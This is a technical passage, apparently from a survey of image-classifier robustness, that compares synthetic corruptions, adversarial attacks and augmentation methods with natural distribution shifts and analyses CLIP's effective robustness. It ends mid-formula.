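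Some corruptions are harder than others, so the usual score compares a model with AlexNet. For corruption $c$, it divides the model's error rates $E_{s,c}$, added up over the five severities $s$, by AlexNet's:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}.$$

The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition and ResNet-50 scores 76.7%. But ResNet-50 also makes 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on unaltered pictures, so its better mCE could simply come from its higher standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues' results support this. Averaged over their corruptions, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to 21.6% and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to 41.6%, a drop of about 35 points for each.

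Another kind of alteration is stylisation, in which a program repaints each ImageNet picture in the style of an artwork, replacing the textures but keeping most of the outlines. A classifier that recognises cats mainly by their fur will fail on a stylised picture of a cat.

Corruptions and attacks both help diagnose why a model fails. If a model's accuracy collapses between the second and third severity levels of motion blur, the added blur is clearly the cause.

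### Adversarial perturbations

An attack looks for the worst small change to a picture rather than a typical one. For a picture $x$ with label $y$, it tries to solve

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\,y),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the pixel values, $L$ is the classifier's loss and $\varepsilon$ is the radius of the $\ell_p$ ball. Whereas an $\ell_\infty$ limit caps every pixel value separately, an $\ell_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attack can concentrate its allowance on a few pixels or spread it thinly.

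*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) gives the exact solution to this problem for a linear classifier under both limits. Suppose a classifier has two inputs and scores the correct class as $3x_1 - 4x_2$. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1, the best attack moves each input by the full 0.1 and lowers the score by $0.3+0.4=0.7$. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.1, it moves the inputs in proportion to their weights, by $-0.06$ and $+0.08$, and lowers the score by 0.5. A picture has many thousands of inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

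Neural networks aren't linear, so the attack proceeds in small steps. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, each step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(f(x+\delta),y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. This method is called projected gradient descent.

Taori and colleagues ran four such attacks, with $\ell_\infty$ limits of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and $\ell_2$ limits of 0.1 and 0.5, on images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The larger $\ell_2$ limit, spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, would change each value by about a third of a brightness level on a 256-level scale. ResNet-50's average accuracy under the four attacks is 21%.

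The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout training and fit it to the perturbed images. A ResNet-50 trained this way, with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3, correctly classifies 57.9% of unaltered ImageNet images and 56.3% under the four attacks. But its accuracy on corruptions is 31.8%, compared with 41.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50, so a model with one of the two main kinds of synthetic robustness doesn't reliably have the other.

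Attacks are most useful for security, where someone may search for a picture that the classifier gets wrong, for example to get a banned image past a filter. No collection of ordinary photographs can test for this. Taori and colleagues stress that adversarial examples are a security problem whether or not they predict anything about natural shifts. A security test should report the result under the strongest attack, since an attacker will use whatever works. Taori and colleagues use the average over four attacks for their comparisons, and they point out that this is no longer a worst case.

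### Correlations for each kind of natural shift

Taori and colleagues calculated every model's effective robustness on each synthetic and natural shift. They then left out the standard models, which lie near the line by construction, and computed Pearson correlations over the rest. A correlation of 1 means the two values rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The single corruptions in the table are the versions saved to disk.

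| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid anchors | YTBB anchors | ImageNet-Vid consistency | YTBB consistency | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Average of attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.70 | −0.12 |
| Stylised images | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.31 | −0.02 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
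| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Contrast | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.61 | −0.54 | 0.15 |

Taori and colleagues summarise synthetic measures as "at most weakly predictive" of natural robustness. That is a fair description of ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. On ImageNetV2, the average of corruptions accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness ($0.25^2$), and attacks account for almost none. It is not a fair description of the consistency shifts. There, attacks account for 71% of the variation on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 49% on YTBB-Robust. The anchor frames are in between, although they are dataset shifts like ImageNetV2. (The paper's main text and its other appendix give slightly different values for some of these correlations, such as 0.24 instead of 0.25, but the pattern is the same.)

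The link between attacks and video frames makes some sense, since both tests ask whether a classifier keeps its answer when the picture hardly changes to a human eye. But a correlation of 0.84 can also arise from a difference between two groups of models. Suppose a fifth of the models are adversarially trained and score five standard deviations higher than the rest on both tests, while within each group the two scores are unrelated. The overall correlation is then

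$$r = \frac{0.2\times0.8\times5^2}{0.2\times0.8\times5^2+1} = 0.8.$$

In this case, the attack score would identify which models had adversarial training but would be useless for choosing between two models without it. A similar effect probably contributes to the real figure, because Taori and colleagues report that the link on consistency shifts appears for adversarially trained models and is largely absent otherwise.

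Adversarially trained networks may also explain why robustness to contrast changes correlates negatively with consistency, because they handle video frames comparatively well but lose accuracy when contrast changes. An average over many corruptions therefore combines some that correlate with consistency at +0.8 and others at −0.6.

Single corruptions seem to be better predictors on some natural tests, but their correlations are fragile. Robustness to brightness changes correlates with robustness on ObjectNet at 0.48 when the program saves the altered images as JPEG files before testing, but at 0.11 when it passes them directly to the model. With dozens of corruptions and seven natural tests, some correlations will also be high by chance.

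### Correlation without benefit

Even if the correlation were reliable, making a model resist the synthetic change might not improve it on natural data. Adversarially trained models average a ρ of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust, so they are considerably steadier than ordinary models of the same accuracy. But the ResNet-50 versions average a τ of −8.5 and −0.7 points on the same datasets, so replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 with one of them would usually lead to more errors on the worst frames.

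The loss comes from lower standard accuracy. The ResNet-50 versions alone have an average ρ of 4.3 points on the first set and 3.9 on the second. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies close to the line, the fall in anchor accuracy must have caused losses of about 13 and 5 points respectively, which is more than the versions gained from added steadiness.

In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the same trade-off image by image on ImageNet's unaltered test set. A ResNet-50 trained against mild $\ell_2$ perturbations was right on 2,140 images that an ordinary ResNet-50 got wrong (4.3%), but wrong on 5,002 that the ordinary one got right (10.0%). With stronger perturbations in training, the figures were 3.6% and 16.9%.

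Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to fine detail that misleads ordinary networks. When they filtered out the finest detail, the ordinary network correctly classified 31.8% of the images that only the adversarially trained network had classified correctly before. This result is suggestive, but they had selected images that the ordinary network got wrong, so almost any change to the images could only raise its accuracy. Cropping 2% from the edges also removed about a third of the images from this group and added a similar number of new ones. Some of the 4.3% therefore probably reflects disagreement that would occur between any two networks.

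Theory doesn't predict a consistent benefit either. Wang and colleagues study a linear classifier with two features, one that always matches the label and a spurious one that usually does. They train the classifier, perturb the training data to attack it, train a second classifier on the perturbed data, and test the second classifier on data where the spurious feature is uninformative. The result depends on how strong the spurious correlation is and how easily each feature separates the classes.

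For example, suppose the reliable feature averages 2 for one class and −2 for the other, the spurious one averages 0.5 and −0.5, and both are equally noisy. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.25 reduces the first average to 1.75 but halves the second, so the new classifier will rely more on the reliable feature. If the spurious feature has the larger separation, the perturbation has the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues confirmed their results on artificial Gaussian data, including with ordinary adversarial training. But photographs don't come with two labelled features, so a developer can't use the theory to predict which case applies.

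Robustness to a simple corruption can likewise correlate with natural robustness even when training on that corruption does little to improve it. Taori and colleagues' testbed includes a network trained on pictures with altered colour saturation. It loses only 1 point on test images with altered saturation, compared with 12 for a baseline network, but on neighbouring video frames it loses 18 points, compared with 19 for the baseline. Brightness has the highest correlation with ImageNetV2 of any corruption in the table, yet a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes has a ρ of −0.28 points there, compared with −0.36 for the ordinary network in the same series.

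### The dispute over colour changes and video

Gu and colleagues found much higher correlations in their study of video frames. Across 24 trained networks, robustness between frames correlated with robustness to changes in hue at 0.95, to changes in saturation at 0.96 and to small sideways shifts at 0.97. They concluded that these alterations are good proxies when no suitable video is available. In Taori and colleagues' testbed, the saved versions of the brightness and saturation changes correlate with the consistency shifts at only 0.15 to 0.26.

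Taori and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Gu and colleagues, unlike Shankar and colleagues, did not have people check the frames. More importantly, they did not adjust for standard accuracy. Their measure counts only anchors that a network classifies correctly, but a more accurate network is still more likely to be right on the next frame and after a change in colour. Accuracy can therefore make the two scores rise together even if they are otherwise unrelated.

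The size of this effect can be large. Suppose video robustness and saturation robustness each correlate with accuracy at 0.97. They would then correlate with each other at $0.97^2\approx0.94$ without any further connection. If the observed correlation is 0.95, the part left after adjusting for accuracy is

$$\frac{0.95-0.97^2}{1-0.97^2}\approx0.15.$$

The 0.97 is invented, but Gu and colleagues did find that more accurate networks were more robust to both video changes and colour changes. Half of their networks were also trained from scratch, with accuracies of 72.5% to 80.4%, and half started from ImageNet training, with accuracies of 83.9% to 88.7%. Anything that improves with ImageNet training would correlate strongly with accuracy across such a set of networks.

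Gu and colleagues' proxy can still be right for the networks they tested. Someone choosing among ordinary networks could use saturation changes to predict which will be steadiest on video, but standard accuracy would probably predict this nearly as well and needs no altered pictures. The proxy fails once developers train on the colour changes, as the saturation-trained network shows. Gu and colleagues avoided that problem by giving all their networks the same simple preprocessing, without colour changes.

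They also doubted that attacks measure the same weakness as video. Fewer than 0.01% of the frame pairs on which a network changed from right to wrong were close enough to count as an adversarial perturbation under the usual limit. The positive values of ρ show that adversarial training can still help with such frames, but it must do so by changing more than the network's behaviour within that limit.

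### ImageNet-R, DeepAugment and real blur

The best evidence for synthetic methods comes from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020). The paper introduced ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, mostly from Flickr. Online workers and then graduate students checked the labels. ImageNet's makers had told their workers to accept photographs only, so these images differ sharply from the training set.

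They also proposed DeepAugment, which distorts training pictures by passing them through a network built to compress or enlarge images. It first alters the network at random, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign. The resulting pictures have odd colours and textures but still show the same objects. The researchers combined DeepAugment with AugMix, an earlier method that mixes simple operations such as shifting a picture and reducing its number of colours.

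| ResNet-50 version | ImageNet, same 200 classes | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.1% | 36.1% |
| Adversarial training ($\ell_\infty$, 4/255) | 74.9% | 31.4% |
| Stylised training pictures | 91.1% | 41.5% |
| AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% |

The combined method gained 10.7 points on the renditions while standard accuracy hardly changed, so τ is clearly positive and nearly all of the gain should count as effective robustness. Taori and colleagues later added these networks to their testbed and found a ρ of 10.2 points for the ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger network, so by their criteria a purely synthetic intervention improved robustness to a natural shift.

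It didn't work on all of them. The same ResNet-50 has a ρ of −0.08 on ImageNetV2, and DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ObjectNet either. Hendrycks and colleagues found similar limits when networks had to sort Google Street View photographs of shopfronts into 20 types of business. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on North American pictures misclassified 27.2% of new pictures from the same region and 56.7% of those from France. With DeepAugment, the error on the French pictures was 59.1%. The team suggests that augmentation mainly helps with texture, whereas French shopfronts differ in architecture and design.

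Adversarial training had mixed results on renditions. The adversarially trained model in the table lost accuracy, but Taori and colleagues found that another, with added layers that remove noise from its internal features, reached a ρ of 22.7 and a τ of 5.7 points. Across all non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-R had a correlation of 0.35 with the corruption average and 0.30 with the attack average. Among models with interventions other than adversarial training, the correlation with the corruption average was 0.76. Corruptions seem to be a reasonable guide to renditions as long as one separates adversarially trained models from those with other interventions.

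Hendrycks and colleagues also compared artificial blur with real blur. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes, and found that every kind of intervention that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. This comparison is closer than most because the photographs have the same defect that the corruption imitates. They call their results on blur and renditions a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. That seems too strong, given the results on French shopfronts, but the evidence does contradict the general claim that robustness to synthetic corruptions is useless on real pictures.

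Taori and colleagues had also found some gains like these. On the YTBB anchor frames, several ResNet-50s trained on corrupted images scored above zero on both measures.

| Corruptions used in training | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | +6.9 | +1.8 |
| Pixelate | +5.4 | +2.0 |
| JPEG compression | +5.4 | +6.3 |
| Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG | +4.8 | +5.0 |
| Gaussian noise | +3.6 | +4.0 |

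The JPEG result is large enough to matter. Training may have made the network less sensitive to video compression, but Taori and colleagues do not settle on a reason. The gains of about two points are close to the margin of error for a set of this size, and none of these methods helped consistently on the other natural shifts. In Shankar and colleagues' tests, training on noise and compression also did not improve consistency between neighbouring frames.

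### Newer comparisons with real conditions

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, examined semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They tested models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, on ImageNet-C's corruptions at the middle severity and on real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The mean score under corruption had a correlation of 0.759 with the score in real conditions.

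| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The correlations don't fully justify Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers can compare models without photographing bad conditions. They use raw scores, so a model that is better at street scenes in general will tend to do well on both tests, which is the objection Taori and colleagues raised against Gu and colleagues. Artificial frost also predicts performance in real fog about twice as well as artificial fog does, the reverse of what one would expect if the corruptions worked because they resembled real weather. The weak result for night is less surprising, since the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. A developer who needs a car to drive in fog or darkness would still have to test it in those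 conditions.

Corruptions can also help to decide which physical tests to run. Wei and colleagues used two existing sets of photographs that show ImageNet pictures on a screen or in print, and recorded which ones 44 classifiers got wrong. They then ran each classifier on 18 corrupted versions of every original picture and ranked the pictures by the average probability it gave the correct class. With mild changes in the camera conditions, testing only the 20% of pictures with the lowest averages found 67% of the failures on screen and 45% of those in print. Ranking by the classifier's confidence in the clean picture found 58% and 36%, and a random choice would find about 20%. The ranking got worse when the researchers swapped corruption scores between pictures of the same class, so the scores contain information about the particular picture. Choosing pictures this way is a more modest use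 of corruptions than predicting which model is more robust, and it reduces the number of physical tests but still requires some.

Models trained on web images may also have already seen a test's corruptions, even if nobody intended it. *LAION-C* (2025) compares ImageNet-C with LAION-400M, a large collection of web images, and finds similar noisy and blurred pictures already in it. The benchmark therefore uses six deliberately artificial distortions, again at five strengths, that are rare even on the web. These distortions are new to the model but less like anything a camera would produce, so a good score is weaker evidence of how the model will perform in ordinary use.

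### Images made by generative models

Image generators offer something between an altered photograph and a new one. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used the generator Stable Diffusion to make test pictures with 14 changes of style or weather at five strengths. For each ImageNet class and each change, they trained a small set of extra weights, $\theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}}$, and added them to the generator's own weights $\theta$:

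$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}}.$$

Raising the shift strength $s$ adds more snow, for example, while keeping the object roughly the same. This makes it possible to record the smallest $s$ at which a classifier fails on a given picture. The ranking of more than 40 classifiers changed with both the type of shift and its strength, so a test with only one level of snow could favour the wrong model.

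The generator itself causes shifts. Even before the researchers added snow, ResNet-50 correctly classified only 68% of the pictures generated from a plain prompt such as "A picture of a dog". Accuracy rose to 74% after they fitted the generator's representation of each class to ImageNet's pictures. The standard test set should therefore be the generated pictures at $s=0$, because a comparison with ImageNet photographs would mix the effects of snow and the generator.

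A strong change can also destroy the object in a picture, and a classifier shouldn't be marked wrong for missing an object that isn't there. Dünkel and colleagues compared a common filter based on CLIP with their own, which combines four similarity scores. Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated pictures no longer show the right class. At the rates they measured, the CLIP filter removes 90 of these but also 324 of the 900 good pictures. Their filter removes 88 bad pictures and 108 good ones. Because the CLIP filter tends to discard the harder pictures, it makes the classifier's drop in accuracy look too small.

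Generated pictures don't fit neatly into Taori and colleagues' definitions, because they are neither modified photographs nor unmodified records of real scenes. *CNS-Bench* specifies the change in advance and applies it to an otherwise similar picture, as a corruption test does, so it is better to group these tests with the synthetic ones, however realistic the pictures look. A natural test set can include changes that its collectors never thought of, such as the shark statues among the ImageNetV2 candidates. A generator can also produce unplanned changes, but they may reflect its training data and errors rather than the places where someone will use the classifier.

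### When a synthetic test is enough

A synthetic test is sufficient when it makes the same change the model will encounter in use. If a company plans to store its customers' photographs at a lower JPEG quality, it can compress its existing test images in the same way and measure the drop in accuracy. The result doesn't need to correlate with accuracy on ImageNetV2. Testing with attacks is also sufficient if there is a known limit on what the attacker can change, although a real attacker may also crop or rotate the picture.

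Synthetic tests also work well for finding faults during development. A sudden drop in performance on blurred pictures after a software update is worth investigating even if the blur is unrealistic. Developers should look at each corruption and severity separately, because an average can hide a failure on one of them.

A synthetic score isn't enough to test a model for a new country, a new camera or a new way of arranging objects. A developer needs at least a small set of real pictures with checked labels. With a thousand pictures, the margin of error for a model's accuracy is about three percentage points, which is too large to rank models with similar accuracy but small enough to easily reveal a loss like the one on French shopfronts.

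Researchers who want to use robustness to a corruption as a proxy for natural robustness can first test it on a varied group of models with both synthetic and natural results. They should compare effective robustness instead of raw accuracy, and check whether the correlation holds without the adversarially trained models. The group should also include models trained on the corruption itself, since developers who know how they will be scored are likely to train on it.

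## Testing models trained on web-scale data

The synthetic methods that helped with renditions did not help on ImageNetV2. In their 2020 comparison, Taori and colleagues found that only one kind of change, training on a larger and more varied collection of images, helped on several natural shifts, though it helped little on ImageNetV2.

| Model | Extra training data | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
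| ResNet-152 | ImageNet's larger collection, 11,000 classes | +2.1 |
| Several ResNeXt networks | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images held by Google | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 |

Ordinary ImageNet models range from about −0.9 to +1.0 on this measure, so EfficientNet-L2 is barely outside that range. It lost 7.5 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while the baseline predicts a loss of 8.6. Gains on some other shifts were larger. EfficientNet-L2 had a ρ of 7.4 on neighbouring frames in YTBB-Robust, and one model trained on extra data reached 29.1 on ImageNet-R, though others gained much less.

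To test whether the amount of data matters by itself, Taori and colleagues trained networks on random fractions of ImageNet, from 1/2 down to 1/32, and on subsets with 500, 250 and 125 of its classes. Accuracy changed with the size of the subset, but ρ on ImageNetV2 did not. More images of the same kind seem to raise accuracy on ImageNetV2 only as much as the line predicts. However, every subset was smaller than ImageNet, so the experiment couldn't detect an effect that appears only with much larger datasets.

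### How CLIP works and how much accuracy it loses

CLIP was the first model to rise far above the line on many of these sets at once. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector) and one that does the same for a text. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes other pairings apart. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AspectCLIP*, write the loss for matching $N$ images to their captions as

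$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\kappa)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot t_j/\kappa)},$$

where $v_i$ and $t_i$ are the vectors of image $i$ and its caption, scaled to length 1, and $\kappa$ is a number that the model learns. A second term matches captions to images in the same way. Suppose a photograph of a retriever has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with two others. If $\kappa$ is 0.1, the fraction is $e^3/(e^3+e^2+e^1)$, so the model gives the right caption a probability of 67%. Training raises that probability.

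A tester can then use CLIP for zero-shot classification, which means classifying images without training it on any labelled ImageNet pictures. The tester writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a golden retriever", and picks the class whose text is most similar to the image.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), OpenAI's paper on CLIP, compares it with ImageNet models on seven natural test sets. A ResNet-101 made about five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and average shifted accuracy by up to 75%. That figure probably overstates CLIP's advantage, because one of the seven sets, ImageNet-A, was filtered in a way that all but guaranteed a low score for a ResNet-101. On ImageNetV2, CLIP lost about 6 points, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models.

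OpenAI's researchers also fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's image vectors, using ImageNet's labelled training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet, and hardly changed on the two video sets. The largest losses were on the renditions of ImageNet-R (4.7 points) and on ObjectNet (3.8 points). Accuracy also fell by 2.8 points on sketches and by 1.9 points on the filtered pictures of ImageNet-A.

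As a result, CLIP lost most of its effective robustness, but this drop overstates the harm. Under the invented baseline used earlier, which subtracts 0.6 from the logit, a model's expected shifted accuracy is 63.7% when its standard accuracy is 76.2%, and 76.2% when its standard accuracy is 85.4%. A model whose standard accuracy rises from 76.2% to 85.4% while its shifted accuracy stays the same therefore loses 12.5 points of ρ. Adapting CLIP in this way makes it slightly less accurate on sketches and unusual scenes, and much more accurate on pictures like ImageNet's.

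Part of CLIP's advantage on the video datasets comes from labels. Youtube-BB has a class called "person", which ImageNet lacks, so a tester has to count an ImageNet model's predictions of "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". With CLIP, the tester can use "person" as a class name. Using each dataset's own class names raised CLIP's average ρ by 5 points, mostly because of gains on a few datasets whose classes match ImageNet's poorly.

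CLIP's gains also don't extend to every kind of shift. According to *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP models had higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts. They were also more accurate under those shifts, except on ImageNetV2. On the benchmark's other tests, they generally brought no improvement. Robustness to new sources of pictures evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to altered pictures, just as adversarial training can make networks robust to attacks but not to new pictures.

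### Which part of CLIP's training matters

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and OpenAI's researchers were careful not to attribute its robustness to any one of them. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the written class names at test time, and the loss function. They ruled out the number of images based on earlier subsampling experiments like those above.

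To test the effect of captions, the researchers needed a set of images with both captions and class labels. Many of ImageNet's training images came from Flickr, so they looked up the original titles, descriptions and tags, and recovered them for 463,622 images. For 94% of these, the text included the class name. They trained one ResNet-50 on the images and text with CLIP's method, and another as an ordinary classifier on the same images with their ImageNet labels. On most of the shifted sets, both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with the text network from OpenAI's trained CLIP raised accuracy but not ρ, although that network had already learned from 400 million captions.

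The researchers then ran the reverse experiment on YFCC-15M, a collection of nearly 15 million captioned pictures from Flickr. Models trained on it with CLIP's method lie above the ImageNet line. The researchers kept the pictures but removed nearly all the language. They first trained a network with SimCLR, which uses no text and teaches a network to give similar vectors to differently altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 11% of pictures whose text named exactly one class, and fine-tuned the network on those as an ordinary classifier.

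| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's method, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then ordinary classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The two had similar effective robustness, so the pictures were enough to produce it.

The wording of the class names affected accuracy but did not usefully improve robustness. In more than a hundred experiments, some wordings raised ρ, but only by making the model less accurate. Fang and colleagues show that mixing a model with random guesses has the same effect. For example, a model with 80% standard accuracy and 68.7% shifted accuracy lies exactly on the invented baseline, so its ρ is 0. Replacing half its answers with random guesses among 1,000 classes lowers these scores to about 40% and 34%. The baseline predicts only 27% shifted accuracy for a model with 40% standard accuracy, so ρ rises to more than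 7 points, although the model is worse on both sets.

CLIP's type of loss, which compares matching and non-matching pairs, made little difference either. Several networks trained on ImageNet with similar losses had little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation is the kind of images CLIP was trained on. Captions still help indirectly, because they let developers train on hundreds of millions of varied images that nobody has sorted into classes.

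This is an argument by elimination. The networks in the main experiments were also much less accurate than OpenAI's best, and the one trained on ImageNet pictures and their full Flickr texts reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Captions could conceivably have an effect at 400 million images that they don't have at half a million. Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to the diversity of the images, but YFCC and ImageNet differ in other ways too, and the experiments don't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of diversity.

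### Removing training images that resemble the test sets

High accuracy could also come from test images, or very similar ones, appearing in the web training data. OpenAI's researchers checked 35 test datasets for images with copies in CLIP's training data. The median share was 2.2%, and the copies rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs where 12.1% of the images had copies. A copy helps only if its caption gives the answer. In a test of where a picture was taken, 21.5% of the images had copies, but their captions often didn't mention the place. The researchers could not check how many copies their program had missed among the 400 million training images, but CLIP's training data could not have included ObjectNet's photographs, which were newer.

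CLIP scored 88% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, lower than a very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels. A search found almost no similar pictures in CLIP's training data. OpenAI's researchers concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation, but avoids it as long as the training data are varied enough to include the kinds of images it is later given.

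Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION-400M, whose contents are public. They measured the similarity of two pictures by the angle between their CLIP vectors. About 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch had near-copies in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% that had near-copies in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy also rose with similarity. A model trained on LAION classified 35% of the sketches correctly when LAION held nothing similar, and up to 69% when it held a copy.

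The researchers then made LAION as unlike the test sets as ImageNet is. They started with a version of LAION that had about 200 million pictures and no near-duplicates, and added ImageNet's training set to it. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION picture that resembled the test picture more closely. They trained a new CLIP model after each round of deletions.

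| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 68.7% | 59.7% | 44.0% | 72.9% | 50.2% |
| Without 8.3 million pictures too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 59.5% | 44.1% | 69.4% | 44.8% |
| Without 5.7 million too similar to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 59.6% | 45.1% | 69.5% | 46.9% |
| Without 12.4 million too similar to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 58.6% | 44.4% | 67.9% | 44.1% |

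An ImageNet model with about 68% standard accuracy would be expected to score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP scored 50.2%, and 44.8% after the first round of deletions removed the training pictures closest to the test images. Those pictures therefore account for only about 15% of CLIP's 36-point advantage. They account for almost none of its advantage on new photographs, as in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

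But the deletions removed a drawing only if it looked more like a particular test picture than anything in ImageNet did, so millions of other drawings remained. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to remove the whole category. They hand-labelled 19,000 pictures from LAION and 12,000 from the test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged mainly by texture, counting pictures with fine, realistic texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. Using classifiers trained on some of these labels, they found that renditions made up at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION pictures, at least 6.4% of what remained after the earlier deletions, and at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

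They set the classifiers to be strict, so that about 98% of the pictures accepted as natural really were. This left 57 million pictures for a training set called LAION-Natural. They also removed pictures of the wrong kind from the test sets. ImageNet-R, for example, contains some that look like photographs.

| Training set, 57 million pictures | Average on natural test sets | Average on rendition test sets |
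|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million natural pictures replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained without renditions, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none on photographs. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A matched that of models trained on ordinary LAION data. An estimated 8% to 14% of the random sample were renditions, and many other pictures were ambiguous. A model trained on this sample did about as well as one trained on the set with 13 million renditions.

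The two papers' results are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its own as a direct challenge to the earlier one. A model trained on many drawings can recognise a drawing of a dog even if neither that drawing nor a close match was in its training data, while a model trained on very few drawings mostly can't. CLIP's high scores on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are therefore weak evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar kind of picture, because its training data included many drawings.

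The researchers expect the same at larger scales, because the accuracy on renditions of a model trained only on natural pictures stayed a steady share of its usual accuracy, about 0.4 for most sets, at every size from 4 million to 57 million pictures. This expectation is reasonable, but collections of billions are far larger than any they tested. Photographs are also harder to investigate this way. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment for ObjectNet, because it is much less clear what counts as an "ObjectNet-like" photograph than what counts as a drawing.

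### Choosing the standard test set

If a model's training data already include sketches, it isn't obvious that ImageNet-Sketch is a shifted test set for it, or that ImageNet is the standard one. Effective robustness depends on which sets are treated as standard and shifted. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard set, mostly lying above the ImageNet models' line, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the standard set was held-out YFCC pictures.

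Neither result reveals much about robustness. A model tends to do worse on a standard set that doesn't match its own training data, which lowers the shifted accuracy one expects of it and so raises ρ. Shi and colleagues' solution is to control for both accuracies at once. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two standard sets, its expected shifted accuracy $\beta(x,y)$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x,y)) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b,$$

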